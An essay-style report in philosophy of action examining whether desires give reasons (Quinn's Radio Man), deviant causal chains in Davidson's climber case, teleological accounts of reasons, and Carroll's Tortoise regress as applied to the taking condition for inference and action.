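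They also hold that a basic desire, one a person has for no further reason, is like a perception in being neither rational nor irrational. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, is more hopeful that we can criticise even what people want for its own sake, though he thinks his earlier explanation of how to do so was wrong.

Radio Man would not gain a reason to turn on radios just by thinking about them repeatedly, as someone who really wants something perhaps does. If the thought that there are radios upstairs kept interrupting his dinner until he went up and turned them on, he would only be more distracted. T. M. Scanlon's version of this idea adds that the desire directs a person's attention to considerations that seem to *count in favour* of what she desires. This might give Radio Man a reason, but only because it adds the appearance of one. Directing attention is clearly functional,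 but whether seeming to count in favour is functional too depends on whether a theory like Millikan's can explain what it is to regard something as a reason.

On a holistic theory, by contrast, no single effect makes a state a desire. Someone who wants tea usually goes to make some, feels the lack of it, finds the thought of it pleasant and thinks that having some is a good idea. Radio Man has only the tendency to act. If a desire needs enough of these tendencies, he may not have one. In the functionalist version, the tendencies he lacks are also causal roles, but some of them involve pleasure or judgements about what is good. If gaining them gave him a reason to act, that reason might come from the pleasure or the judgements, and not simply from his having more dispositions.

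Quinn thinks that Radio Man has a reason only if he thinks that turning on radios leads to something good or away from something bad. Like other recognition requirements, this seems too demanding for animals and small children. Thinking that something is good also doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. If Radio Man came to believe, without evidence, that it is good for radios to be on, Smithies and Weiss think that he would have no more reason to turn them on than before. He could then say what he saw in turning them on, but he would be more like Galahad than like someone with a good reason. A Teleologist could say that the belief is itself a functional state, but explaining the function of a baseless belief would not make it any better supported.

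Smithies and Weiss conclude that Radio Man has no desire to turn on radios, because they think that all basic desires provide reasons. But this doesn't save the dispositional theory of desire, which Quinn attacks. Quinn was unsure whether Radio Man's state was a desire, but said that it could not ground reasons in either case. The theory is false if we reserve the word "desire" for states that do more than move people to act, and if we keep the theory, some desires give no reasons.

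### A reason too weak to notice

Someone could also insist that Radio Man has a reason, but a very weak one. Mark Schroeder has a general explanation of why we tend to overlook such reasons. When people say there is "no reason" to do something, they usually convey that there is no reason worth acting on, which may be true even if there is a weak one. Smithies and Weiss apply this explanation to Davidson's example of a man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. They think feeling the yen gives him a reason to drink it, although he has a much stronger reason not to make himself ill.

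Applied to Radio Man, this reply implies that the bare functional state is enough by itself to give him a reason. But as Smithies points out, we can suppose that turning on the radio has no downside. Even a very weak reason should then be decisive. Suppose that Radio Man is waiting for a bus next to a silent radio and has nothing better to do. If his drive gives him a weak reason, he makes a small mistake by leaving the radio off, and a friend who noticed should advise him to turn it on, which is very hard to believe.

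A stronger drive should also give a stronger reason. Theories that equate desires with dispositions to act usually treat a desire's strength as its power to control action. A drug that doubled this power would then make the man's reason to turn on radios twice as strong. A defender of the weak reason can deny that its weight depends on the strength of the drive, but then has to say what it does depend on, and Quinn describes very little else that could determine it.

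Radio Man would have a reason to turn on a radio if he felt uneasy until he did, since turning it on would relieve him. Perhaps people find the reply tempting because they imagine this unease. But it is not part of Quinn's example, and it would give Radio Man the same reason to take a pill that got rid of it.

The view that drives give reasons also has a theoretical motive. *What's Special about Humeanism* explains that many people are drawn to basing reasons on desires because reasons should typically motivate us, and desires do. This requirement is sensible, but even if every reason must be able to move a rational person, it does not follow that everything that moves a person is a reason.

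### What is good about a radio that is on

Other philosophers, including Scanlon, Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Jonathan Dancy, conclude more generally that our reasons come from what is good about the things we want, not from our wanting them. Dancy remarks that wanting to do something silly does not make it any less silly. If Anna turns on the radio to hear a concert, her reason is that the concert is worth hearing. Radio Man has no such reason, because there is nothing good about a radio merely being on.

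This reply appeals to a fact about the concert rather than to something missing from Radio Man's state. That fact is not a functional state of anyone. The view also fits Lewis's madman, whose reason to move his hand comes from how bad the pain is, not from what he is driven to do.

Preferences are more difficult. Smithies thinks that someone who prefers gin to vodka has a reason to order gin, even though gin is not a better drink. Scanlon and the others can answer that gin is worth ordering because this person will enjoy it more. But people also want things they will never enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on desire mentions Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to succeed for their own sake. Suppose he leaves the club money in his will. From a neutral point of view, a win for his team is no better than a win for its rivals, and he will not be alive to enjoy it.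 Yet he seems to have a reason for the gift that someone with no interest in hockey lacks.

Ben's example makes it plausible that caring about something can give a person reasons. But besides having a tendency to make his team win, Ben is glad when they win, worries before big games and remembers his favourite players with affection. So one can think that his desire gives him a reason without thinking that Radio Man's drive does. Smithies and Weiss think that all basic desires give reasons, and Scanlon denies this. They all agree that Radio Man's drive gives him no reason, and disagree about him only over what he lacks.

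### If turning on radios had saved lives

Quinn does not say how the man came to have his drive. The following history is this report's addition to the example. Suppose that the man's ancestors had radios and lived for thousands of years in a valley that often flooded, where the only flood warnings came over the radio. People with an inherited tendency to turn on silent radios heard the warnings and ran uphill, while many of the others drowned, so the tendency spread. The man has inherited it, but he lives on a hill that never floods.

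His drive now has a selected function. If he saw a silent radio and did nothing, something in him might have failed to work properly, which we could not say of Quinn's man. His ancestors benefited from the drive, and he would probably not exist if they had lacked it. So the first three steps of the inference from functions to reasons now hold, including the claim that the state *should* cause the behaviour.

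But he doesn't seem to have any more reason than before. If he stood on the hill beside Quinn's man, who got his drive from a blow to the head, turning on the silent radio in front of them would have the same results whichever of them did it. Neither would enjoy it or see any point in it, so if one has no reason to do it, neither does the other. If the hill could flood after all, both would have a reason, and so would a neighbour without any such drive.

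The history might still be useful as evidence. If the man learned why his family turns on radios, it would be sensible for him to check whether floods are still a danger. But then his reason to check comes from what he has learned, and anyone else living on the hill who learned it would have the same reason.

*Pleasure and Desire* suggests that a desire represents the adaptive value of an option, and so can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. On this view, a desire always involves some pleasure or displeasure, so the man's drive would not count as one. If we added the pleasure, his desire might represent turning on the radio as adaptive, which would be incorrect on the hill. Even a correct desire of this kind might not give him a reason, because a man can learn that some act would leave him with more descendants and reasonably not care.

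A Teleologist who follows Millikan would distinguish the two men. Millikan and Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, not simply a state that disposes someone to act. The tennis player's belief about double faults is therefore not a desire to commit them, since causing them is not its function. On this view, Quinn's man has no desire to turn on radios if his drive has no function, while the man on the hill may have one.

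The reason the Teleologist should attribute to the man on the hill is less clear. His act has the distal purpose of saving lives, and it will achieve this in the normal way only if someone is broadcasting a flood warning. The three steps used to derive Ashwin's reason for buying lilies therefore imply that one of the man's reasons is that someone is broadcasting a flood warning. The further step from reasons to beliefs implies that he believes this, even though he may know that the station plays only dance music.

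Millikan could avoid this result, as with the lilies, by appealing to the beliefs that guided the man. He acts on the belief that the switch will turn on the radio, so his reason for pressing the switch is that it turns on the radio. This is a reason to choose the switch over the volume knob, but it does not give him a reason to want the radio on, and the saved lives are no longer part of the explanation.

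For Stout, the man's purpose depends on what the process behind his action is sensitive to, so the history makes no difference. That process can be sensitive to which switch works, but not to whether there is a flood. Stout could therefore say that both men act to get the radio on, but not to save lives.

A Teleologist might object that this standard for when a drive gives a reason is too strict, since hunger also spread because it kept our ancestors alive, and a hungry man clearly has a reason to eat. But we can explain his reason without mentioning his ancestors. He needs food, he will enjoy it, or, as Smithies and Weiss would say, he feels attracted to eating it. Suppose that none of this were true and he had only an inherited tendency to put food in his mouth, which had spread because it helped people survive. He would then be in the same position as the man on the hill.

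## The climber who loosens his grip: a reason that causes an act without being acted on

Radio Man sees nothing worthwhile in turning on a radio. Most people do see something worthwhile in what they do, but even when this causes them to act, they may not be acting for a reason. Donald Davidson's 1973 example of a climber illustrates this and shows that the kind of causal theory he had defended in 1963 is incomplete.

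### Why Davidson added a cause

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. A pro attitude may be a desire, a moral view or a passing fancy. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action, and claims that it causes the action.

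Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unwittingly alerts a prowler. Davidson thinks the man did one thing, which we can describe either as flipping the switch or as alerting the prowler. The man's desire and belief show what appealed to him about flipping the switch, but not what appealed to him about alerting the prowler, because he didn't know he was doing that.

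In Davidson's theory, a "reason" is a pair of attitudes, whereas an agent's reason in Alvarez's sense is a consideration, such as Mike's need for cash. But Davidson is also trying to explain what makes one of a person's reasons the one they act on.

Davidson includes a cause in his account because people can have a reason for what they do and yet not do it for that reason. A cook may want a tasty stew and believe that sage would improve it, but put in sage only because she thinks it is parsley. In another example, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Both desires make sense of the poisoning, but the man may have acted on only one of them, and he may be wrong about which. We could not work it out from a complete list of his beliefs and desires. Davidson says the man acted on the desire that made him do it.

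A. I. Melden proposed that we explain an action by its setting, without mentioning causes. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and he raises his arm. In this setting, raising his arm is signalling. Davidson replies that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but this description doesn't show that it was the reason *why* he raised it, since he might have been waving to a friend.

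When Davidson's paper came out, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with restoring the causal view to dominance. One argument against that view was that causes fall under laws, and no law covers what people do when, for example, somebody threatens them. Davidson imagines a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on those pages, and it would be almost as silly to look for a law about hurricanes and catastrophes. If a law covers the two events, it describes them in other terms. In the same way, a desire can cause an action even if no law mentions desires.

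### The man on the rope

Davidson warned in a footnote that his two conditions might not be sufficient, but he was optimistic that someone could complete them. By the time he wrote "Freedom to Act" (1973), he had lost this hope.

Davidson first discusses a case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's belief and desire caused the death, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning, in which pulling the trigger fires the gun and the bullet hits the victim. Davidson is not sure whether this requirement would handle the pig case, and he is more worried about cases where the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent.

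A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. But he had a primary reason for letting go, and it caused his hand to open. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

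We could also require that the climber's belief and desire first make him *want* to loosen his hold, and that this want then loosen it. Davidson thinks this only gives us two causal connections to worry about instead of one, since the new want might unnerve him too. Intentions do not obviously help either. Philosophers of action now widely think that intentions are not reducible to beliefs and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a man who has just formed the intention to drop his companion has even more to be nervous about. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, identifies the immediate cause of the slip as the climber's awareness of what he is thinking of doing. This suggests why adding attitudes does not solve the problem, since the climber can be aware of each one and be horrified by it.

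### Richard and the rich subordinate

Butterfill's case of Richard suggests that the problem would remain even if a definition of action excluded the climber, who does not really do anything when his hand opens. Richard favours a subordinate because he believes that she is wealthy, and he wants her to think well of him. If he thought that wealthy people respond well to favouritism, her wealth might be his reason. But he thinks they are above being impressed by it, and he can't help favouring her even though he expects this to defeat his purpose.

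Richard's favours are actions. For example, he gives his subordinate the best office to win her good opinion, and he would not have done it without his belief about her money. But her money is not his reason for giving her the office, because as far as he can see, her having it makes the gesture useless. So a belief can help to cause a purposeful act even when what the person believes is not one of their reasons for acting.

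Butterfill uses this case to argue against a simpler view than Davidson's, that whatever a person believes is one of his reasons if he acts on the belief. Strictly speaking, the case is not a counterexample to Davidson's theory. Richard's desire for her good opinion and his belief that she is rich do not make up a primary reason, because he does not believe that favouring her will win her good opinion.

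But Davidson still has to say why Richard favours her. In 1963 he allowed that someone who says he did a thing "for no reason" may mean he had no reason except that he wanted to do it, and perhaps Richard simply wanted to favour her. Butterfill finds it quite plausible that Richard acts for no reason. The philosopher David Velleman distinguishes being moved by a motive from acting for a reason. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he writes that Davidson "mistakenly conflated" the two, because a motive can move someone who is not responding to anything as a justification.

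### Guidance

The usual diagnosis is that the attitudes in these cases do not cause the behaviour "in the right way". In Bill Brewer's version, the climber's belief and desire are a reason for letting go, but the fact that they are a reason makes no causal difference.

Suppose the climber in Davidson's example believed he could get rid of the other man only by pulling hard on the rope to release a catch. This thought would horrify him just as much, and his hand would still go slack. If he were acting on his belief, he would pull. So in the original example, it is only luck that his movement matches his belief about how to get rid of the other man.

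This suggests that an act must be sensitive to the content of the attitudes that cause it. The climber's movements must fit what his attitudes recommend, and keep fitting it as he acts. If he is letting the rope out on purpose and notices a ledge where the other man could stand, he can tighten his grip again. Content can make some difference even when he loosens his grip without meaning to, since he would have kept hold of the rope if he had been thinking about lunch, so making a difference isn't enough.

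Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks control is so basic to agency that he would stop trying to save causal theories and start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance. But a causal theorist can also appeal to guidance if she can explain it as a causal process, and the comparison with the climber who would have pulled the rope is a first step towards that explanation.

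Guidance does not distinguish Richard from someone who acts for a good reason. He has perfect control over his favours, and they are sensitive to what he believes about his subordinate's wealth. He would stop if he learned that she was penniless, and he might start favouring another subordinate who came into money. To exclude Richard, we have to require sensitivity to how the content of a belief *bears on* the agent's purpose. By his own standards, her wealth counts against favouritism, so a process sensitive to this would have stopped him. This requirement correctly excludes Richard, but it relies on the idea of one thing counting for or against another, which is part of what we wanted to explain.

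Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *On deviant causal chains* (2009), denies that we need a general criterion for the right kind of causal chain. He thinks each type of action has its own. The climber must control the movements of his hands, but a person can kick a ball without controlling every movement of her legs. This may be true of bodily movements, but Richard's case suggests that, for any type of act, we also need to know what connects the act to a reason.

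### Competence

Jennifer Hornsby discusses another kind of deviant chain in *Agency and Alienation*. Someone tries to raise his arm, and a neuroscientist intervenes and makes it go up. Hornsby thinks that if anyone raised the arm, it was the scientist. The scientist might even make sure that the arm always moves exactly as the person is trying to move it. The movements would then be sensitive to what he was trying to do, though perhaps he still would not be the one making them. (If the scientist never used any judgement of her own, one could also regard her as an elaborate artificial nerve, so this case is not decisive.)

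According to Hornsby, a person raises her arm intentionally if and only if it rises because she tries to raise it and, in trying, she exercises her capacity to raise it at will. The scientist pre-empts this capacity. People with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, do not exercise it when a hand moves against their will. The climber presumably has the capacity to let go of a rope, but he does not exercise it when his hand goes slack.

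Richard, however, exercises many capacities of this sort when he arranges for his subordinate to have the best office. To exclude him, we need a more specific competence to respond to reasons. He no doubt has it, since he usually does what he thinks will work. But he does not exercise it when he favours this subordinate. If he had, he would have treated all his subordinates alike.

An account based on competence therefore gives the right answer in both cases, but only if we already know when an act manifests a competence. The climber correctly worked out that loosening his hold would free him from the weight. This was competent practical thinking, and it led to his hand opening. If we say that the opening did not manifest his competence because the competence did not produce it in the right way, we still have to explain what "the right way" is, which was the original problem.

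Hornsby admits that her account is circular and does not offer it as an analysis. She thinks it may still be instructive, because it shows that moving one's body on purpose involves capacities of the whole human being. Perhaps nobody can do better. But if an account takes the competence to respond to reasons for granted, we cannot use it to work out how much of that competence we could explain by what a person's states were selected to do. Millikan's treatment of the hoverfly, which shows competence only when its success has a normal explanation, suggests a way to avoid the circularity.

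### Causing an act as selection favoured

Butterfill points out that a Teleologist can explain "the right way" in terms of function, though he does not develop the idea. On Millikan's view, beliefs and desires helped our ancestors by working together in practical thinking. An explanation of how this normally succeeded would not include people who trembled so badly that they happened to do what they wanted. The climber whose grip fails is therefore like a male hoverfly that the wind turns towards a female.

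Richard's belief also fails to do what it should. It should combine with his opinion of rich people to keep him from playing favourites, but instead it causes the favouritism. So this account too gives the right answer in both cases. It also has an advantage over the other two, because it identifies the right causal route by its history, without assuming that we know what it is to respond to a reason. It has the same drawback as in the Swampman case, since it implies that a perfect copy of the climber with no evolutionary history could not let go of the rope for a reason, even if he calmly decided to.

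A more serious difficulty is that selection may favour ways of causing behaviour that have nothing to do with reasons. Suppose the climber's ancestors collected eggs from cliffs in roped pairs, and when one slipped, both often fell. Some had hands that went slack at the horrifying thought that letting go would save them. They survived more often, and the climber has inherited this reaction. His belief and desire now open his hand in the way selection favoured, but he still does not let go for a reason. Similarly, Richard might have inherited a tendency to fawn on the rich because it often benefited his ancestors. His belief that the woman is rich would then make him fawn, as selection favoured, even though he still thought her wealth made fawning pointless.

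A Teleologist can answer that these reactions use a belief as a trigger, whereas the general function of beliefs is to serve as premises. The inherited reaction can only open the climber's hand, but the same belief, used as a premise, could lead him to hold on more tightly if he wanted to save his companion, or to warn the other man if he felt his own fingers tiring. So she should say that attitudes cause an act in the right way when they cause it through practical thinking that works in the way selection favoured.

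I think this is the most promising of the three accounts, partly because it can include what was right about the other two. Practical thinking of this kind is sensitive to how a belief bears on a purpose, and its history explains why we have it and what counts as doing it competently. But the Teleologist has to say more about what it is to use a belief as a premise. Some philosophers think it involves taking what one believes to support what one does, and it is not obvious that a selected function could amount to that.

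If the account works, function is part of what it is to act for a reason. Two climbers might have the same belief and desire, and their hands might open in the same way, but one drops his companion on purpose and the other's hand slips from nerves. On this account, the first climber's desire to be rid of the weight counts as the reason he acted on because his practical thinking worked as it should.

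But this is true only of functions that involve beliefs, ends and inferences, and the thermostat's strip has no such function. The proper working of the first climber's thinking also does not count in favour of dropping his companion, just as a thumbscrew's proper working does not count in favour of crushing thumbs.

### Whether the agent has gone missing

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman complained that the causal theory leaves out the agent even when nothing deviant happens. On this theory, a desire and a belief cause a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this occurs. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

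Velleman thinks the causal story is adequate for people who are in some way estranged from what they do. His examples include an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and a person who says afterwards, "It was my resentment speaking, not I." Beliefs and desires cause these people's actions, just as they cause everyone else's. So Velleman concludes that something must be added to the story to cover full-blooded action. Butterfill reports that, for Velleman, a concern for acting in accordance with reasons drives practical thought.

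Davidson had answered a similar objection in 1963. Melden thought that if desires caused our actions, we would be helpless victims of what went on inside us. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause needs somebody to do the causing. Some causes have no agents, including the states of a person that are his reasons. When such a state causes what he does, he is still the agent.

Hornsby accepts that reasons explain actions causally, but she rejects the causal story philosophers usually tell. She thinks the agent disappears from it because philosophers treat a woman's wanting something as an item inside her that causes what she does, and then reduce what she does to a movement of her body. This leaves a chain of events in which we cannot find the woman. But if a driver slams on her brakes, the action is *her* slamming on the brakes, so we cannot identify it without mentioning a driver.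 Hornsby notes that Alfred Mele, who keeps the usual causal story, agrees with her that some of Velleman's problems go away once we acknowledge that an agent is a human being who acts.

This seems a good reply to the general complaint, but it does not explain what is special about the addict, who is also a human being who acts. Velleman's concern for acting in accordance with reasons might explain it, if the addict lacks this concern or it does not influence her. But this concern, like other states, can cause behaviour in the wrong way. A climber might be so anxious to do only what he has good reason to do that his hands shake and he drops the rope.

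## The Tortoise and Achilles: whether acting for a reason requires recognising it as one

Ruth sees that it is raining and takes her umbrella to work. A large umbrella outside a café has a moisture sensor and opens when the sensor gets wet. The rain explains both events, but it seems to be Ruth's reason for taking her umbrella and not the café umbrella's reason for opening. Perhaps the difference is that Ruth takes her umbrella because she recognises that the rain counts in favour of taking it. Butterfill holds that acting for a reason requires something like this, and the climber whose hand goes slack seems to lack it.

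Critics think this proposal faces a dilemma. If recognising a reason means having a further belief, Ruth must apply that belief too, which threatens a regress. If it means only being disposed to respond in a certain way, it is hard to see what distinguishes her from the café umbrella, which also has dispositions. The best-known version of the regress comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue about logic.

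### An argument that never reaches its conclusion

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles catch up with the Tortoise and sit down on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down a small piece of Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

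Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise points out that a reader might accept this and still reject Z because he doubts A or B. Another reader might accept A and B but not that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles naturally asks it to accept what it is missing:

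- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as he has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that it must now accept Z, since Z follows from A, B and C. But that is another conditional, the Tortoise replies, and someone might fail to see that it is true:

- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well, but still not Z. Achilles protests that logic will now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise answers that whatever logic requires is worth writing down, so Achilles has to add E, the premise that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Some months later, the narrator finds them still adding premises. The notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says several million are still to come.

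Carroll does not explain what went wrong. A and B already entail Z, so adding C does not make the argument stronger. Achilles's mistake was to agree that the Tortoise needed another premise. The Tortoise had enough premises from the start but did not draw the conclusion, and accepting another premise is not the same as drawing it.

### From the rain to the umbrella

Suppose that the rain is Ruth's reason for taking an umbrella only if she also believes that the rain is a reason to take one. Someone as stubborn as the Tortoise could believe both things and still not take the umbrella. We could add the belief that these two facts together are a reason to take it, but he could believe that too and still not take it. If acting on a belief always required another belief about reasons, nobody would ever take an umbrella for a reason.

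The Tortoise's refusal to accept Z is bizarre, but people often believe they have a good reason to do something and still fail to do it. Tom knew that overtaking would not impress Ayesha, and he overtook anyway. So believing that something is a reason does not by itself explain why one person acts on it and another does not.

There is also a regress in the other direction. Ruth presumably has grounds for thinking that rain is a reason to take an umbrella, such as the fact that she will get wet without one. If she has to recognise a reason to respond to it, she must already have recognised these grounds as grounds, and so on.

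The two regresses cast doubt on the idea that a mere cause of Ruth's action becomes a reason she acts on once she also believes that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. They do not show that she lacks this belief, which most adults surely have.

### Fun and suffering

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, takes Carroll's regress seriously but argues that reasoning requires something like recognition. He asks what it is to infer that the streets are wet from the beliefs that it rained last night and that, if it did, the streets are wet. The climber's case suggests that inference requires more than these beliefs causing the conclusion.

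A more direct causal link would not be enough either. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive. Whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, that thought directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he does not infer the second thought from the first.

Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose her umbrella was her father's, rain reminds her of him, and her hand goes to the umbrella whenever she thinks of him, even if she is not going out. Her belief that it is raining would then cause her quite directly to pick up the umbrella, but the rain would not be her reason for picking it up.

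According to Boghossian, the depressive does not take his first thought to support his second. Under the *taking condition*, a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of this. She can be wrong about whether they support it and still be reasoning.

Boghossian thinks the taking condition also explains why a mathematician, but not a scientist, should worry on hearing that her premises only make her conclusion likely. The difference seems to lie in how each of them takes her premises to bear on her conclusion. A second thing he thinks it explains is why an ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic in one step, even if it follows from them. Without a proof, she cannot take the axioms to support the theorem.

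Boghossian sets practical reasoning aside, and Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, doubts that the condition applies to it. Someone who decides to bring an umbrella because she intends to stay dry moves from one intention to another. She does not take the proposition that she will stay dry to support the proposition that she will bring an umbrella. But a looser condition does apply to action. It requires Ruth to take the rain to count in favour of bringing an umbrella, and to bring one because she takes it that way.

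### Why taking is so hard to explain

If taking is a belief about what justifies what, it may be too sophisticated for children. In one of Boghossian's examples, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He works out that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is reasoning, but he may not have the concept of one belief justifying another.

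We could instead say that Luke believes a simple conditional linking his premises to his conclusion, but this conditional is like Carroll's C. To avoid the regress, it must stay in the background rather than become another premise. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases her conclusion on it, and the taking condition was supposed to explain what it is to base a conclusion on something.

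Another suggestion is that the rain is Ruth's reason if she would mention it when asked why she took the umbrella. Boghossian objects that her answer may be good evidence of her reason but cannot make the rain her reason, because her reason must have led her to act at the time. This seems right. If she took the umbrella because it was her father's, telling a colleague later that she took it because of the rain doesn't change why she took it.

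Boghossian finds it more promising to think of reasoning as following rules. Someone who follows a policy of replying immediately to any email that calls for an answer treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply. Ruth might follow the rule "If it is raining, take an umbrella." Rules would also explain why people can draw conclusions about things they barely understand. Someone who hears that no Malament-Hogarth space-time has a Cauchy surface, and that a certain space-time is a Malament-Hogarth one, can conclude that it has no Cauchy surface without knowing what any of this means.

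Ruth's rule is to take an umbrella if it is raining. But to be guided by the rule, she seems to need some state that represents it. She grasps the rule, notices that it is raining, and infers that she must take an umbrella. If every inference involves following a rule, and following any rule involves an inference, nobody can do either. Boghossian distinguishes this regress from Kripke's problem, because it would arise even if there were a plain fact about which rule Ruth had in mind. Sellars describes a similar regress about obeying the rules of a first language.

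He does not think we can avoid the problem by explaining rule-following in terms of dispositions, since the rule someone follows should explain why she has her dispositions. He does not think an automatic mechanism outside her awareness would help either. Such mechanisms may produce many quick judgements, but he wants to explain reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she goes from one belief to another. He concludes that rule-following is probably a basic notion, which nobody can analyse without circularity. He adds that reasoning may then be as hard for a naturalist to explain as consciousness.

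On this view, Ruth follows a rule and the café umbrella does not, which is no doubt true, but the view does not explain the difference between them. Wright (2012) agrees that automatic mechanisms cannot satisfy the taking condition, and concludes that we should give it up. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people gain by inference, and that we do not need it to understand what inference is, though he does not think it is incoherent.

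### The tennis player's backhand

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more optimistic about the regresses. He argues that in basic cases a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by having a vivid intellectual impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, not by inferring that they support it. To explain how this leads her to draw the conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The player's intention controls his strokes without his having to infer from it what to do.

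Boghossian also thinks that taking can be tacit. People learn explicit rules for operating a phone and later follow them while thinking about other things, but try to recall the rules when something goes wrong. Similarly, if Ruth reaches for her umbrella while thinking about work, she might tacitly take the rain to be a reason.

The tennis player's case shows that a general intention can guide an action without a further inference. But if his intention can guide him without his recognising that he should act on it, perhaps Ruth's belief that it is raining and her wish to stay dry can also guide her without such recognition. Boghossian would answer that without an aim and a taking, there would be only an association, as in the depressive's case. That answer shows that something must distinguish reasoning from association, but it might not be the recognition of a reason.

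Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, follows Marcus in arguing that Boghossian's impressions and two more recent proposals do not stop the regress. Boyle (2024) suggests that taking is less than an explicit belief but more than a blind disposition, and Peacocke (2026) proposes that it is an attitude of its own kind. Melis argues that if a step in reasoning is acceptable only when some attitude supports it, that attitude will need another to support it, whatever we call it.

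Boghossian could reply that the impression needs no further support, just as a perception needs none. That would stop the regress, but he would then have to explain why the step from the rain to the umbrella needs support when the impression does not. One could also deny that taking comes before the step. Perhaps Ruth treats the rain as a reason *in* taking the umbrella. Then she has no earlier attitude to apply, but the taking condition requires that her treating the rain as a reason lead her to act, and it can hardly do that if it doesn't come before the act.

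### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, but is shown in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. Ruth shows her grasp of the rule by taking her umbrella when it rains, leaving it at home when it doesn't, and turning back at the gate if she has forgotten it on a wet day. She need not have another thought between the rule and what she does.

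The café umbrella also opens when it is wet and stays closed when it is dry. If it stays closed in a downpour, it is broken, but we would not say it has gone against a rule it had grasped. In this remark, Wittgenstein tells us to stop looking for further interpretations, but he does not tell us what makes Ruth's behaviour an exercise of understanding.

Broome tries to explain rule-following as a disposition both to act in a certain way and for acting in that way to seem right relative to the rule. Someone who picks 125 at random does not find it right in this sense, and there is nothing for her to check. But someone who says that nine sixes are 54 can check her answer, for example by taking 6 from 60. Part of the answer's seeming right is that it would stop seeming right if it failed her check. Even if she never checks it, she is open to correction, so what seems right to her can differ from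 what is right.

Suppose Ruth picks up her umbrella because there are drops on the window, and doing so seems right to her. Then she looks outside, sees that a sprinkler is wetting the glass, and puts the umbrella back. The café umbrella opens under the sprinkler and stays open, but an engineer could add a camera and make the umbrella close when the sky is clear. It is not obvious whether opening would then "seem right" to the umbrella until the camera detected a clear sky. Broome says that the attitude of seeming right "either consists in, or is manifested by, a complex disposition". If it consists in a disposition, the improved umbrella may have a primitive version of it. If the disposition only manifests the attitude, we still need to know what the attitude is.

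*Broome on reasoning and rule-following* objects that Broome has not answered the problem raised by Wittgenstein and Kripke. Someone who followed a quus-like rule might indeed find 5 just as right each time she checked. But Broome's main aim is to distinguish reasoning from mere causation, and he can do this without saying what determines which rule she is following.

He also denies that following a rule requires any thought about reasons. Someone who plays at not stepping on the lines in the pavement finds it right to shorten her step when she comes to one. She need not think she has any reason to avoid the lines, and may even chide herself for avoiding them. This is a good argument that people can follow rules without thinking about reasons, but it also shows that following a rule is not enough for acting for a reason. If Ruth carried an umbrella in the rain merely as such a game, she would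 not be acting on anything she took to favour carrying it.

### Responding to reasons before deliberating

In "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder note that people deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. Because her bag is already heavy, Ruth might stop at the door to consider whether to take the umbrella. If she could act for a reason only because she had deliberated about it, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to stop and deliberate, and so on. They argue that requiring only that she *could* have deliberated does not help.

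They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither voluntary nor deliberative. They think that once we admit such processes exist, we can see them everywhere. Deliberation is very useful in difficult situations, but people deliberate using the same capacities that let them respond to reasons without deliberating.

These processes also operate in people who do think about what they ought to do. In Broome's example, someone comes to believe that she ought to take a break from work. Often she just finds herself intending to take one, though she may also reason her way from the belief to the intention.

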